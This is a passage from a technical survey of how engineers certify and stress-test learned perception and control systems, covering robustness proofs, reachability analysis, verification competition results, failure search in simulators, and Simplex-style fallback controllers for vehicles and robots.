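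Engineers have to estimate p_A from samples, so the certificate is statistical. If the classifier gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at this noise level. Getting the same answer for 10,000 copies would raise the radius only to about 1.60. The method scales to large networks, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that it requires retraining the classifier under noise. The car would also have to run its detector many times per image, because the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the original network.

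A statistical certificate from smoothing can be wrong if the samples were unrepresentative, but otherwise no input within the radius changes the answer. A bound on the average miss rate, or the conformal guarantees in the previous section, would allow some failures even if the samples were perfectly representative.

### When the network steers a vehicle

Each steering command changes the situation in which a network gives the next one, so a proof about single commands does not show that a car stays on the road. To verify this closed loop, engineers compute reachable sets, which contain every state the car could be in:

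1. Start with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds.
2. Bound the network's commands over that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the car could reach before the next command.
4. Repeat from the new set, checking at each step that it contains no unsafe state.

The 12 test problems that Sasaki and colleagues describe include a simplified car steered by a network with 500 hidden units. The car's starting coordinates can vary by only 0.05, and it must reach a small target area within 10 seconds. The network gives a command every 0.2 seconds, so a verifier has to follow the set of possible states through 50 steps. In another problem, a network controls a car's acceleration, and the verifier must prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to slow down.

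Loose bounds are especially damaging in a loop. Suppose a car is up to 0.4 m from the centre of its lane and the network moves it halfway back at each step. After three steps it is at most 0.05 m away. A verifier that bounds the position and the command separately has to allow for a move of up to 0.2 m in either direction, so its bound grows to 0.6 m, then 0.9 m, then 1.35 m. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in the 2026 comparison, reduces this growth by expressing the commands as linear functions of the car's state and combining them with a polynomial description of its motion. Such tools have improved steadily, and *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found that returning entrants had become up to ten times faster.

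Reachable sets usually cover a fixed period, but a barrier certificate can cover unlimited time. It is a function B of the car's state, s, with three properties:

- B(s) is zero or less for every starting state.
- B(s) is positive for every unsafe state.
- If B(s) is zero or less, it is still zero or less after the next step.

Together these mean that the car can never reach an unsafe state. In the lane example, suppose wind can also push the car by up to 0.3 m per step, and the car leaves its lane when it is more than 1.5 m from the centre. Let B be the distance from the centre minus 1 m. From anywhere within 1 m, the network brings the car to within 0.5 m and the wind adds at most 0.3 m, so the car stays within 0.8 m. A car that starts within 1 m therefore never leaves its lane, provided the assumptions about the wind and steering are right.

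Finding a suitable B for a realistic vehicle is difficult. Researchers can train another network to act as a safety certificate, but they must then verify that network too. Ladner and colleagues include 12 learned certificates for control tasks, and the best verifiers proved six correct and found counterexamples to the other six. In a related set of 80 tasks on the stability of a controller for a small drone, the winner produced 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, these tasks represent the drone's motion with a small network trained to imitate its physics, so errors in the imitation could make a proof wrong about the real drone.

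### Repairing a network that fails

A counterexample identifies one failure, but engineers usually want to remove the whole region of failures around it. Veritex, a 2022 tool by Yang and colleagues, does this for ReLU networks. It computes the set of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, uses examples from that set to adjust the network's parameters, and repeats the analysis to check that no unsafe inputs remain. Yang and colleagues demonstrated it on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

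If y had to stay above 0.45, the tiny network above would fail at a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, where y is 0.4. Adding 0.1 to every output would fix this but also raise the score for images of empty roads, which could cause false alarms. Changing y to h₁ − 0.4h₂ would raise the lowest value to 0.46 and affect only inputs for which h₂ is above zero. Either change produces a different network, so engineers would have to repeat every earlier proof and test.

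### What current tools can prove

VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 entries, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table gives some of the winner's results.

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per task | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
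| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

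Tools for verifying the aircraft networks have improved a lot. When researchers first studied these properties, verification took from seconds to days and sometimes did not finish. Three tools now solve all 186 tasks, and the winner completed many of the proofs in about two seconds.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every task for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow changes to only a single pixel, while the transformer tasks allow changes to the whole image and involve more complicated operations than ReLU. The organisers of several image benchmarks removed the easiest cases, so these results do not show what share of ordinary images a verifier could handle. No tool proved any of the traffic sign networks robust, even for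 the smallest changes tested, which is discouraging for road use.

Verifying larger networks also takes more memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that standard tools must fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on one graphics processor. The paper splits this data across several processors with methods adapted from the training of large models.

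A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues penalised 94 answers from the verifier NeuralSAT for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and rejected one answer from the winner. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks and received full points. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs would be hard to expose. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

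AI may make verifiers easier to build. Researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which came second in the main track with 3,108 tasks solved and no penalties.

### Language models

Language models are harder to certify, partly because they are much larger than most of these networks. Text also has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens, which is too many to test individually. According to *Beyond Red-Teaming*, errors in the bounds build up across a transformer's attention layers until the results are too loose to be useful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most defences for language models,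 including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantees.

One workaround is to verify a small component. In the sentence-classification tasks in the table, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to detect, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. Researchers generate reworded versions of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and use a verifier to try to prove that the small network gives the right answer throughout the box. The winner found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes. But a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof may not cover a new rewording that a user types, because its numbers may fall outside the box.

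*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower guarantee about a complete language model by bounding the probability that its response to one prompt has a stated property. The property can be anything that a deterministic program can check, such as whether the response contains a private email address. The tool explores possible responses as a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and separately adds up the probabilities of the finished responses that pass and those that fail.

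Suppose that finished responses with a total probability of 0.70 pass and others with a total of 0.10 fail. The remaining 0.20 could pass or fail, so the probability of passing is between 0.70 and 0.90. If the developer requires at least 0.95, the prompt is certainly too risky. The tool can establish this once it finds failures totalling just over 0.05, but to certify a prompt as safe it must find passing responses totalling 0.95. That becomes harder for longer responses, because the probability is spread over a number of possible responses that grows exponentially with length.

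Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, in tasks covering private data, insecure code and toxic language. It certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method did, with fewer runs of the model. They also applied it to randomly chosen prompts and concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model and task, at least 42% of a set of adversarial contexts were risky. These results about very large models are sound, but they mostly establish that the models can fail. They also depend on the checking program recognising the harm in question.

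### Proving the wrong property

The main criticism of certification is that the property people can prove is rarely the one they need. A car company wants its detector to find all pedestrians, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. The company can prove robustness around each of its photographs, but those proofs do not cover people wearing reflective strips if no photograph shows them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the same point about weather, whose effects often cannot be described as simple changes to pixels.

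The National Academies suggest using generative models to describe such changes. A generator can turn a few numbers into an image, for example by producing a camera view of a car ahead from its distance. A verifier can then cover a range of distances instead of a range of pixel values, which makes the property more meaningful. In Ladner and colleagues' results, the winner solved 20 of 21 tasks of this type, and all 72 tasks in which a generator distorted handwritten digits. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it leaves out reflective strips if the generator never learned to draw them.

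The criticism is weaker for networks with a few well-understood inputs. The aircraft networks receive five numbers that describe an encounter between two planes, so engineers can state directly which advice would be wrong in which situation. Another benchmark, from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, tests networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. One property to be proved is that the estimate changes in the expected direction as sensor readings change, which matters for planning maintenance. Seven tools solved all 62 tasks, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

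### Assurance cases

Safety engineers rarely rely on one proof. They write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. An assurance case for night driving might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car stops in time if the detector reports a person at least 40 m ahead | Closed-loop proof |
| Small changes in brightness do not hide a person | Network proofs for sampled photographs |
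| The detector misses at most 2% of people on representative night roads | Statistical test |
| The car slows down when conditions leave its operating envelope | Tests of the monitor and controller |

The table also makes gaps easier to find. For example, none of its claims covers someone who steps out 20 m ahead, so the company would need another argument or a lower speed limit. And the choice of "representative" roads is a human judgement that no proof in the table supports.

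Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why testing alone cannot show that a critical system is reliable enough. Such systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Engineers relying only on random tests would need about three billion without a failure to establish that rate with 95% confidence. Traditional engineering supplements tests with a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned systems at present. They also regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

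They recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check its behaviour, for example by switching to a verified backup controller. These systems are easier to prove correct because engineers can design them conventionally and keep them simple. EASA's aviation guidance also combines several kinds of evidence, covering the training data, the learned model and the conditions in which the component operates. It allows for supervision during use where developers cannot fully explain the model.

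Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive the road, which usually requires machine learning too. They propose layering different kinds of guard to reduce dependence on any one learned component. For instance, a conventional program could brake for any solid object that a radar detects ahead, without recognising it as a person. As with the thermal camera suggested earlier, engineers would need evidence that the two sensors seldom fail together.

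## Stress testing: searching for the conditions that cause failure

When a system is too large to prove safe, engineers can run it under difficult conditions and look for failures. In most stress tests, they treat the system as a black box, choosing the inputs and recording the results without analysing the internals. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider black-box testing the only feasible option for many large, complex systems.

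### Three aims

Suppose engineers test the car and its pedestrian detector in a simulator. At each step they can choose disturbances, such as the pedestrian's next movement, the street lighting and the noise in the camera image. A sequence of disturbances, x, determines what happens in the simulation, f(x). A safety requirement, ψ, defines what counts as a failure. Corso and colleagues distinguish three aims:

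- Falsification looks for any x for which f(x) breaks ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the x with the highest probability, p(x), among those that break ψ.
- Failure probability estimation calculates how often a random x would break ψ if each disturbance were as common as it is in real use.

Falsification might find a failure in which a pedestrian changes direction six times in two seconds. This proves that the car can fail, but hardly justifies a redesign. The most likely failure might involve a pedestrian who pauses at the kerb and then steps out, and engineers would want to fix that first. To decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, they need the total failure rate. Finding the most likely failure and estimating the total rate both require a model of how common each disturbance is, which engineers build from data or expert judgement.

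### Why random testing is not enough

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run random scenarios and count the failures. If the rate is r, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − r)^N. To support a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, engineers need enough successful runs that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.000001)^N = 0.05

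This gives an N of about 3 million. If each run takes ten seconds, one computer would need almost a year. For a rate of one in a billion, the same formula gives the three billion tests mentioned in the previous section.

If a single run fails, the engineers need about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim. If they change the detector to fix the failure, they have to start counting again. Measuring a rate takes even more runs than showing that it is low. A standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if the failure rate is one in a million.

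### Falsification

A search can find failures much faster if it measures how close each run came to failing. Falsification tools therefore give each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't.

Engineers usually write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, □(d ≥ 1) means that d, the distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian, is always at least 1. The robustness of a run is the lowest value that d − 1 reaches. A run in which the car's closest distance to the pedestrian is 4 m scores 3, and one in which it is 1.5 m scores 0.5. The second run is closer to failure, so the search should try variations on it. One of these might bring the car to 0.4 m from the pedestrian, which violates the requirement and scores −0.6.

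Scores for more complicated requirements can be poor guides to how close a system is to failure. In one of the survey's examples, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The robustness score at each moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100, where h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically, the score is 1,500. Reducing the vertical distance to 50 feet is more dangerous but leaves the score unchanged. Engineers can rescale the variables, or score them separately and let an algorithm choose which score to reduce at each stage.

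Many algorithms can search for a low score. Simulated annealing makes a random change to a scenario and keeps the change with probability

exp(−β(c_new − c_old))

where c is the score and β controls how selective the search is. It always keeps a change that lowers the score. If β is 2 and a change raises the score by 0.5, it keeps the change 37% of the time. Accepting some worse scenarios can get the search out of a dead end, such as a series of scenarios in which the pedestrian comes from the left when the car fails only if someone comes from the right.

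The number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with their length. If a pedestrian has five possible movements at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences. Path-planning algorithms reduce the work by building a tree of situations. Once a sequence has brought the car close to the pedestrian, the algorithm can try several continuations from that point without searching for the opening moves again. The simulator must be able to return to an earlier situation exactly.

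### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train an agent to find the most likely failure. At each step, the agent receives the state of the simulation and chooses the next disturbance. Its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Mark Koren and Ritchie Lee, who co-wrote the survey, helped develop the method.

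Suppose that at each step a pedestrian has an 80% chance of walking normally, a 10% chance of pausing and a 1% chance of breaking into a sprint, and that the car fails in two of these scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Car fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four normal steps and a pause | 0.041 | −3.2 | Yes |
| Three normal steps and two sprints | 0.00005 | −9.9 | Yes |
| Five normal steps | 0.33 | −1.1 | No |

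The last scenario is the most probable, but a penalty of 1,000 would rule it out. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent gets the highest reward from the pause, which is 800 times as likely as the two sprints.

The trained agent responds to each situation as it arises rather than planning a whole sequence in advance, which makes long scenarios easier to handle. However, according to Corso and colleagues, training can require many simulations and can be unreliable.

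The result is only as realistic as the probabilities engineers assign. If they underestimate how often people pause in the road, the agent will tend to find other failures. Some researchers also penalise disturbances that break traffic laws, because having another driver ram the car might otherwise be the easiest way to cause a collision.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Engineers draw N scenarios from an artificial distribution, q, and estimate the failure rate as

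(1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × F(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if scenario i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the scenario's weight. A scenario that is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road has a weight of 0.001.

Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves both a broken street lamp and a pedestrian in reflective strips, and the car fails in 10% of these encounters but in no others. The true rate is one in a million. If engineers use this combination in half of 10,000 runs, each of those runs has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. They can expect about 500 failures, which gives the right answer:

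500 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 0.000001

The standard error is about 4%. Random testing would need more than 500 million runs to be as precise.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if engineers overlook a kind of failure. Suppose the car also fails in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, for an unrelated reason, so that the true rate is about 11 in a million. There is a 95% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary runs will include such a failure. The estimate would then still be about one in a million, with the same small standard error. If one does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 200 in a million.

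Large weights therefore suggest that q is a poor choice. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, combining the estimate with ordinary random sampling. Under the ideal q, every scenario would be a failure and the estimate would have no random error, but constructing that q requires already knowing the failure rate. Algorithms instead approach the ideal q in stages. The cross-entropy method, for example, runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those closest to failure, makes similar ones more common and repeats.

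### Mapping failures and reducing them

A search can also map where a model tends to fail. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, trained search agents to do this for models that classify images, summarise text or generate pictures. For the image classifiers, the agent chose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation, and earned more reward the more confident the classifier was in a wrong answer. The table compares how many failures were found by the agent and by five simple search methods, including random search.

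| Model | Task | Random search | Best simple method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying images | 33 | 44 | 499 |
| ResNet | Classifying images | 22 | 22 | 153 |
| EfficientNet | Classifying images | 13 | 22 | 109 |
| BART | Summarising text | 35 | 42 | 109 |
| T5 | Summarising text | 33 | 35 | 83 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images | 31 | 31 | 85 |

The agents found 2.4 to 11 times as many failures as the best simple method. They also concentrated on fewer kinds of change, so AlexNet's 499 failures probably include many instances of the same weakness.

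A person then looks at the map and chooses which failures matter. A car company in a tropical city could ignore failures in snow. Sagar and colleagues retrained each model on the chosen failures. For Stable Diffusion, this reduced the ratio of men to women in images of certain professions from 1.65 to 1.16. But after retraining, a different failure tends to become the worst. BART's most common failure had come from deleting a random word, and after retraining it came from repeating one. They suggest repeating the process until the remaining failures are acceptable. The failures could also serve as training examples for the monitors described earlier.

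Searching this way is slow for a robot, which has to physically attempt a task to show whether it fails. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of attempts by training a network on a limited set of successes and failures. The network represents each scene as a point, with scenes that had the same outcome close together. A search agent then moves among these points and predicts each new point's outcome from its nearest known neighbour, so it can explore without moving the robot.

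In simulation, the method predicted the outcome of 21 unfamiliar variations with 61% to 80% accuracy, depending on the task. If successes and failures were about equally common, 61% is not much better than guessing. The predictions were still useful for choosing training data. On an object-lifting task, retraining on the failures the method ranked highest raised accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%. Retraining on all known failures used about seven times as much data and reached only 85.5%.

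### Predicting real failures from generated scenes

Engineers can now use image and video generators to test a robot in scenes that nobody has set up. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edit photographs from a robot's cameras to change the lighting, the background or nearby objects. They then measure how much each edited image differs from ordinary ones in the robot policy's internal representation.

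The two policies both succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions, so the researchers set a threshold that 35% of ordinary images exceed. If 90% of the images edited in a certain way exceed it, the predicted success rate for that change is 10%. Compared with the results of more than 500 real attempts under 12 conditions, the predictions had an average error of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The researchers describe 0.19 as roughly the noise to expect from 20 attempts per condition, but the standard error from 20 attempts is at most 0.11, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the error.

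The ranking of conditions was more useful. The method correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would lower the success rate much more than having a person stand nearby. The real success rate fell to about 10% with the table at a different height and hardly changed with the person there. After the researchers collected about an hour of training data in each of the three conditions where the method predicted the lowest success, the success rate in those conditions rose to two to seven times its previous level.

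An edited photograph shows only the start of an attempt. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses a video generator to simulate the whole attempt. From the first camera images and the robot's planned movements, the generator produces the next images, which the policy uses to choose its next movements. The researchers checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real attempts. For their best policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across four kinds of change, though this is weak evidence because it is based on so few points. The predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones.

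The researchers also searched for unsafe behaviour. When told to close a laptop, the simulated robot did so with scissors still on the keyboard. When told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand. They rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way. These results are more convincing than the correlation because each is a confirmed failure.

A video generator may produce many harmless futures before it shows a failure. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, steer it towards a failure that an engineer describes in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". The generator starts from random noise, which determines the video it produces. Another model, which interprets video, estimates the probability that the video matches the description, and the method adjusts the noise to raise this score:

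log p(yes) − log p(no)

A second score penalises noise that is very unlikely to occur at random, because such noise tends to produce impossible videos. In tests on a simple simulated car whose possible movements the researchers knew exactly, removing this penalty led to many false predictions of failure.

On recordings of 100 failed robot attempts, steering raised the share of failures that appeared in the generated videos from 54% to 94%. Because all of these attempts had failed, the figure does not show how often steering would predict failure for a safe action. The researchers then retrained a robot policy, giving less weight to demonstrations that had succeeded in reality but failed in the steered videos. The policy's success rate on real tasks rose from 39% to 71%.

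Conventional simulators can also predict real performance if they match the scene closely. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds simulated scenes automatically from a video of the real one. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, the average correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.911, and the simulator rarely made serious mistakes in ranking policies. This is enough to choose the better of two policies, but a high correlation does not guarantee an accurate failure rate, as the Veo simulator's low predictions show.

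### Covering combinations of conditions

The searches so far concentrate on areas that look dangerous. Combinatorial testing instead spreads tests evenly, so that every combination of a few conditions appears at least once. It works because many software failures depend on only two or three conditions occurring together. With three conditions that each have two values, there are eight possible tests, but four are enough to include every pair:

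| Test | Lighting | Clothing | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Plain | Dry |
| 2 | Day | Reflective | Wet |
| 3 | Night | Plain | Wet |
| 4 | Night | Reflective | Dry |

The saving grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of values. But pairwise tests can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. If the detector failed only on reflective clothing at night on a wet road, it would pass all four tests in the table.

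*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) applies the same idea to training data. Its example has four animals and three features: whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. The data contain 10 of the 12 possible pairs of feature values, a coverage of 0.83. One missing pair is having hair and not bearing live young, so a platypus would be outside the data.

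Coverage can help predict whether a model will work somewhere new. In research that Lanus and Freeman describe, a model trained to recognise planes in images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a model trained on northern images did equally well on southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the pairs in the southern images than the southern images covered of the pairs in the northern ones. In another study, adding a few images chosen to fill such gaps improved accuracy more than adding the same number chosen at random.

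Engineers first have to decide which conditions to list. Lanus and Freeman describe checking these choices by removing one combination from the training data at a time, retraining the model and testing whether it performs worse on that combination. For satellite images of aircraft, the hour of day affected both precision and recall, the season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum angle affected neither. Simple coverage also counts a pair as present even if it occurs only once, though a learned model may need many examples.

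Robustness toolkits help produce test images. Shakarian cites Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit as a step towards better benchmarks for metacognition. It alters images in ways that could plausibly occur in use, such as adding blur or simulating a different sensor, so that engineers can measure how quickly a vision model's accuracy falls. These changes are "natural" in contrast to the worst-case pixel changes that verifiers consider. The programme of METACOG-25's *Second Workshop on Metacognitive Prediction of AI Behavior* (2025) includes a talk on combining such tests with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output.

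### When the simulator is wrong

A failure in a simulated test may be caused by the simulator rather than the system being tested. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated tests in which robots put objects into thin-walled containers. In one case, the robot placed a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine, PhysX, then wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's wall and pushed the two apart in a single step. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, it flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

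Across five such tasks, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained an error of this kind. That does not mean the errors caused all 40, because some attempts might have failed anyway. The researchers estimated the policy's true success rate in several ways:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As the benchmark reported it | 83.1% |
| Replaying the affected attempts with a limit on how fast objects can separate | 87.3% |
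| Leaving out the affected attempts | 98.0% |

The replay repeats the robot's recorded movements even when the can stays in the basket, so it cannot show what the robot would have done next. Leaving out the affected attempts assumes that they were no harder than the others. Correcting the calculation in PhysX gives more direct evidence. The policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts with the correction, compared with 89 without it.

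These errors are especially troublesome in stress testing because the search algorithm looks for anything that produces a failure. If making the simulator throw a can is easier than making the robot drop it, the search may find little besides simulator errors. Zhou and colleagues also found that PhysX cannot restore a saved situation exactly once objects are touching, which is a problem for algorithms that build a tree of situations. The most reliable check is to repeat a failure with real equipment, as Choromanski and colleagues did with the scissors.

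Testing in a simulator can also miss failures. Majumdar and colleagues' method cannot detect a change that leaves the image the same, such as an increase in an object's weight. When Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model towards collisions before it had trained on any, it could not produce them. A search for pedestrian failures would never find the problem with reflective strips if the simulator's pedestrians never wore them.

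### When a search finds nothing

If the simulator is accurate, a million random runs without a failure are evidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A directed search that finds no failures in as many runs doesn't support any particular rate, because it doesn't sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road. The value of finding none depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

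Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the car has a certain kind of serious failure. If their search would find the failure 80% of the time when it exists, finding nothing lowers that chance to 17%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. Engineers can estimate a search's success rate by planting faults in the system and counting how many the search finds, but an unknown failure may be harder to find than the faults they thought to plant.

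Coverage measures provide another check. Corso and colleagues describe one, the size of the largest region that contains no tested scenario. A failure can still lie between tested scenarios, and the gaps are hard to close when scenarios have many variables. With ten values for each of six variables, a complete grid requires a million runs. Only a proof can rule out every failure in a region, and neither a proof nor a search covers conditions that the engineers left out.

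## Acting on a warning: fallback, deferral and extra computation

A warning makes a system safer only if something changes because of it. Engineers in control theory, the study of systems that continually measure and correct their own behaviour, worked on this problem long before neural networks became common. They treat a learned detector as a component that can develop a fault, like a pressure sensor that drifts or a valve that sticks, and ask whether the closed loop stays safe despite the fault. For the car, that loop runs from the road through the camera, detector, controller and brakes, and back to the road.

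*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) applies this approach to driving. It represents a network's output as the true state of the world plus an error, without modeling how the network turns an image into that output, and concentrates on missed detections and measurement noise. A survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), describes fault tolerance as error detection combined with recovery.

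### Detecting a fault from a residual

A classic way to detect a fault is to predict a measurement and compare it with the real one. The difference is called the residual:

r = y − ŷ

where y is the measurement and ŷ is the prediction. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the detector reports a pedestrian standing 30 m ahead. A tenth of a second later she should be 28.5 m away. If the detector now reports 28.3 m, the residual of −0.2 m is probably noise. If it reports 34 m, the residual is 5.5 m, and either the detector or the prediction is wrong.

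*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) combines plausibility checks with sensor checks and reliably detects errors in speed and position that are large enough to affect safety. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) also tries to identify which part of the perception system has failed. This helps the system recover. For example, a car could ignore a faulty camera and keep using its radar.

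A residual can reveal a pedestrian who suddenly disappears from the detector's output, but not one the detector has never reported, because there is no earlier position to predict from. Even short disappearances are dangerous. In a simulated test in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the driving software Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost her for a few images and planned a new path as if she were not there. By the time it detected her again, it was too late to avoid a collision.

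*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured a similar effect in simulated highway driving. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception system's output for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Carrying the vehicle's last known position forward for half a second might have prevented some of these crashes.

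### Switching while the backup can still recover

The Simplex architecture, pioneered by Lui Sha, is a standard design for recovery. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can verify, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects between them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment. The complex controller is now often a neural network.

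The switch must act while the backup can still recover. For the car, suppose the backup brakes hard. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. Suppose the detector misses a person standing 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and a monitor has to raise the alarm.

| Road | Deceleration | Braking distance | Longest safe delay | Impact speed after a 1-second delay |
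|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7.5 m/s² | 15 m | 0.67 s | 31 km/h |
| Wet | 5 m/s² | 22.5 m | 0.17 s | 40 km/h |

A monitor that takes half a second is fast enough on the dry road but too slow on the wet one, even if it never misses a failure. Slowing from 15 m/s to 10 m/s on the wet road cuts the braking distance to 10 m and makes the longest safe delay nine times as long, at 1.5 seconds.

Engineers therefore need to know the backup's recoverable region, the set of states from which it can still reach safety. Barrier certificates are one way to define this region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that conditions computed in advance take little computation to check while the system runs, but are too restrictive if the underlying certificate covers too small a region. The switch then takes control from the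 network even when it is operating safely.

Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system for a small rover that drives along corridors. The safety monitor and backup use only distance measurements from a laser scanner, and run in a separate virtual machine so that a software failure or cyberattack on the neural network's side cannot disable them. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the backup limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. After a stop, a person has to approve the return to the neural network. The researchers made the safety zones smaller at the sides than in front because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only about two metres wide.

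*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to perception. Its backup detects obstacles with a geometric algorithm that is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This gives a distance at which detection is guaranteed, and so a maximum speed from which the car can always stop. In ten simulated runs where the learned driving system missed an obstacle in the lane, the car crashed every time without the backup. With the backup it never crashed, but it also never finished the route, because each test ended when the car stopped.

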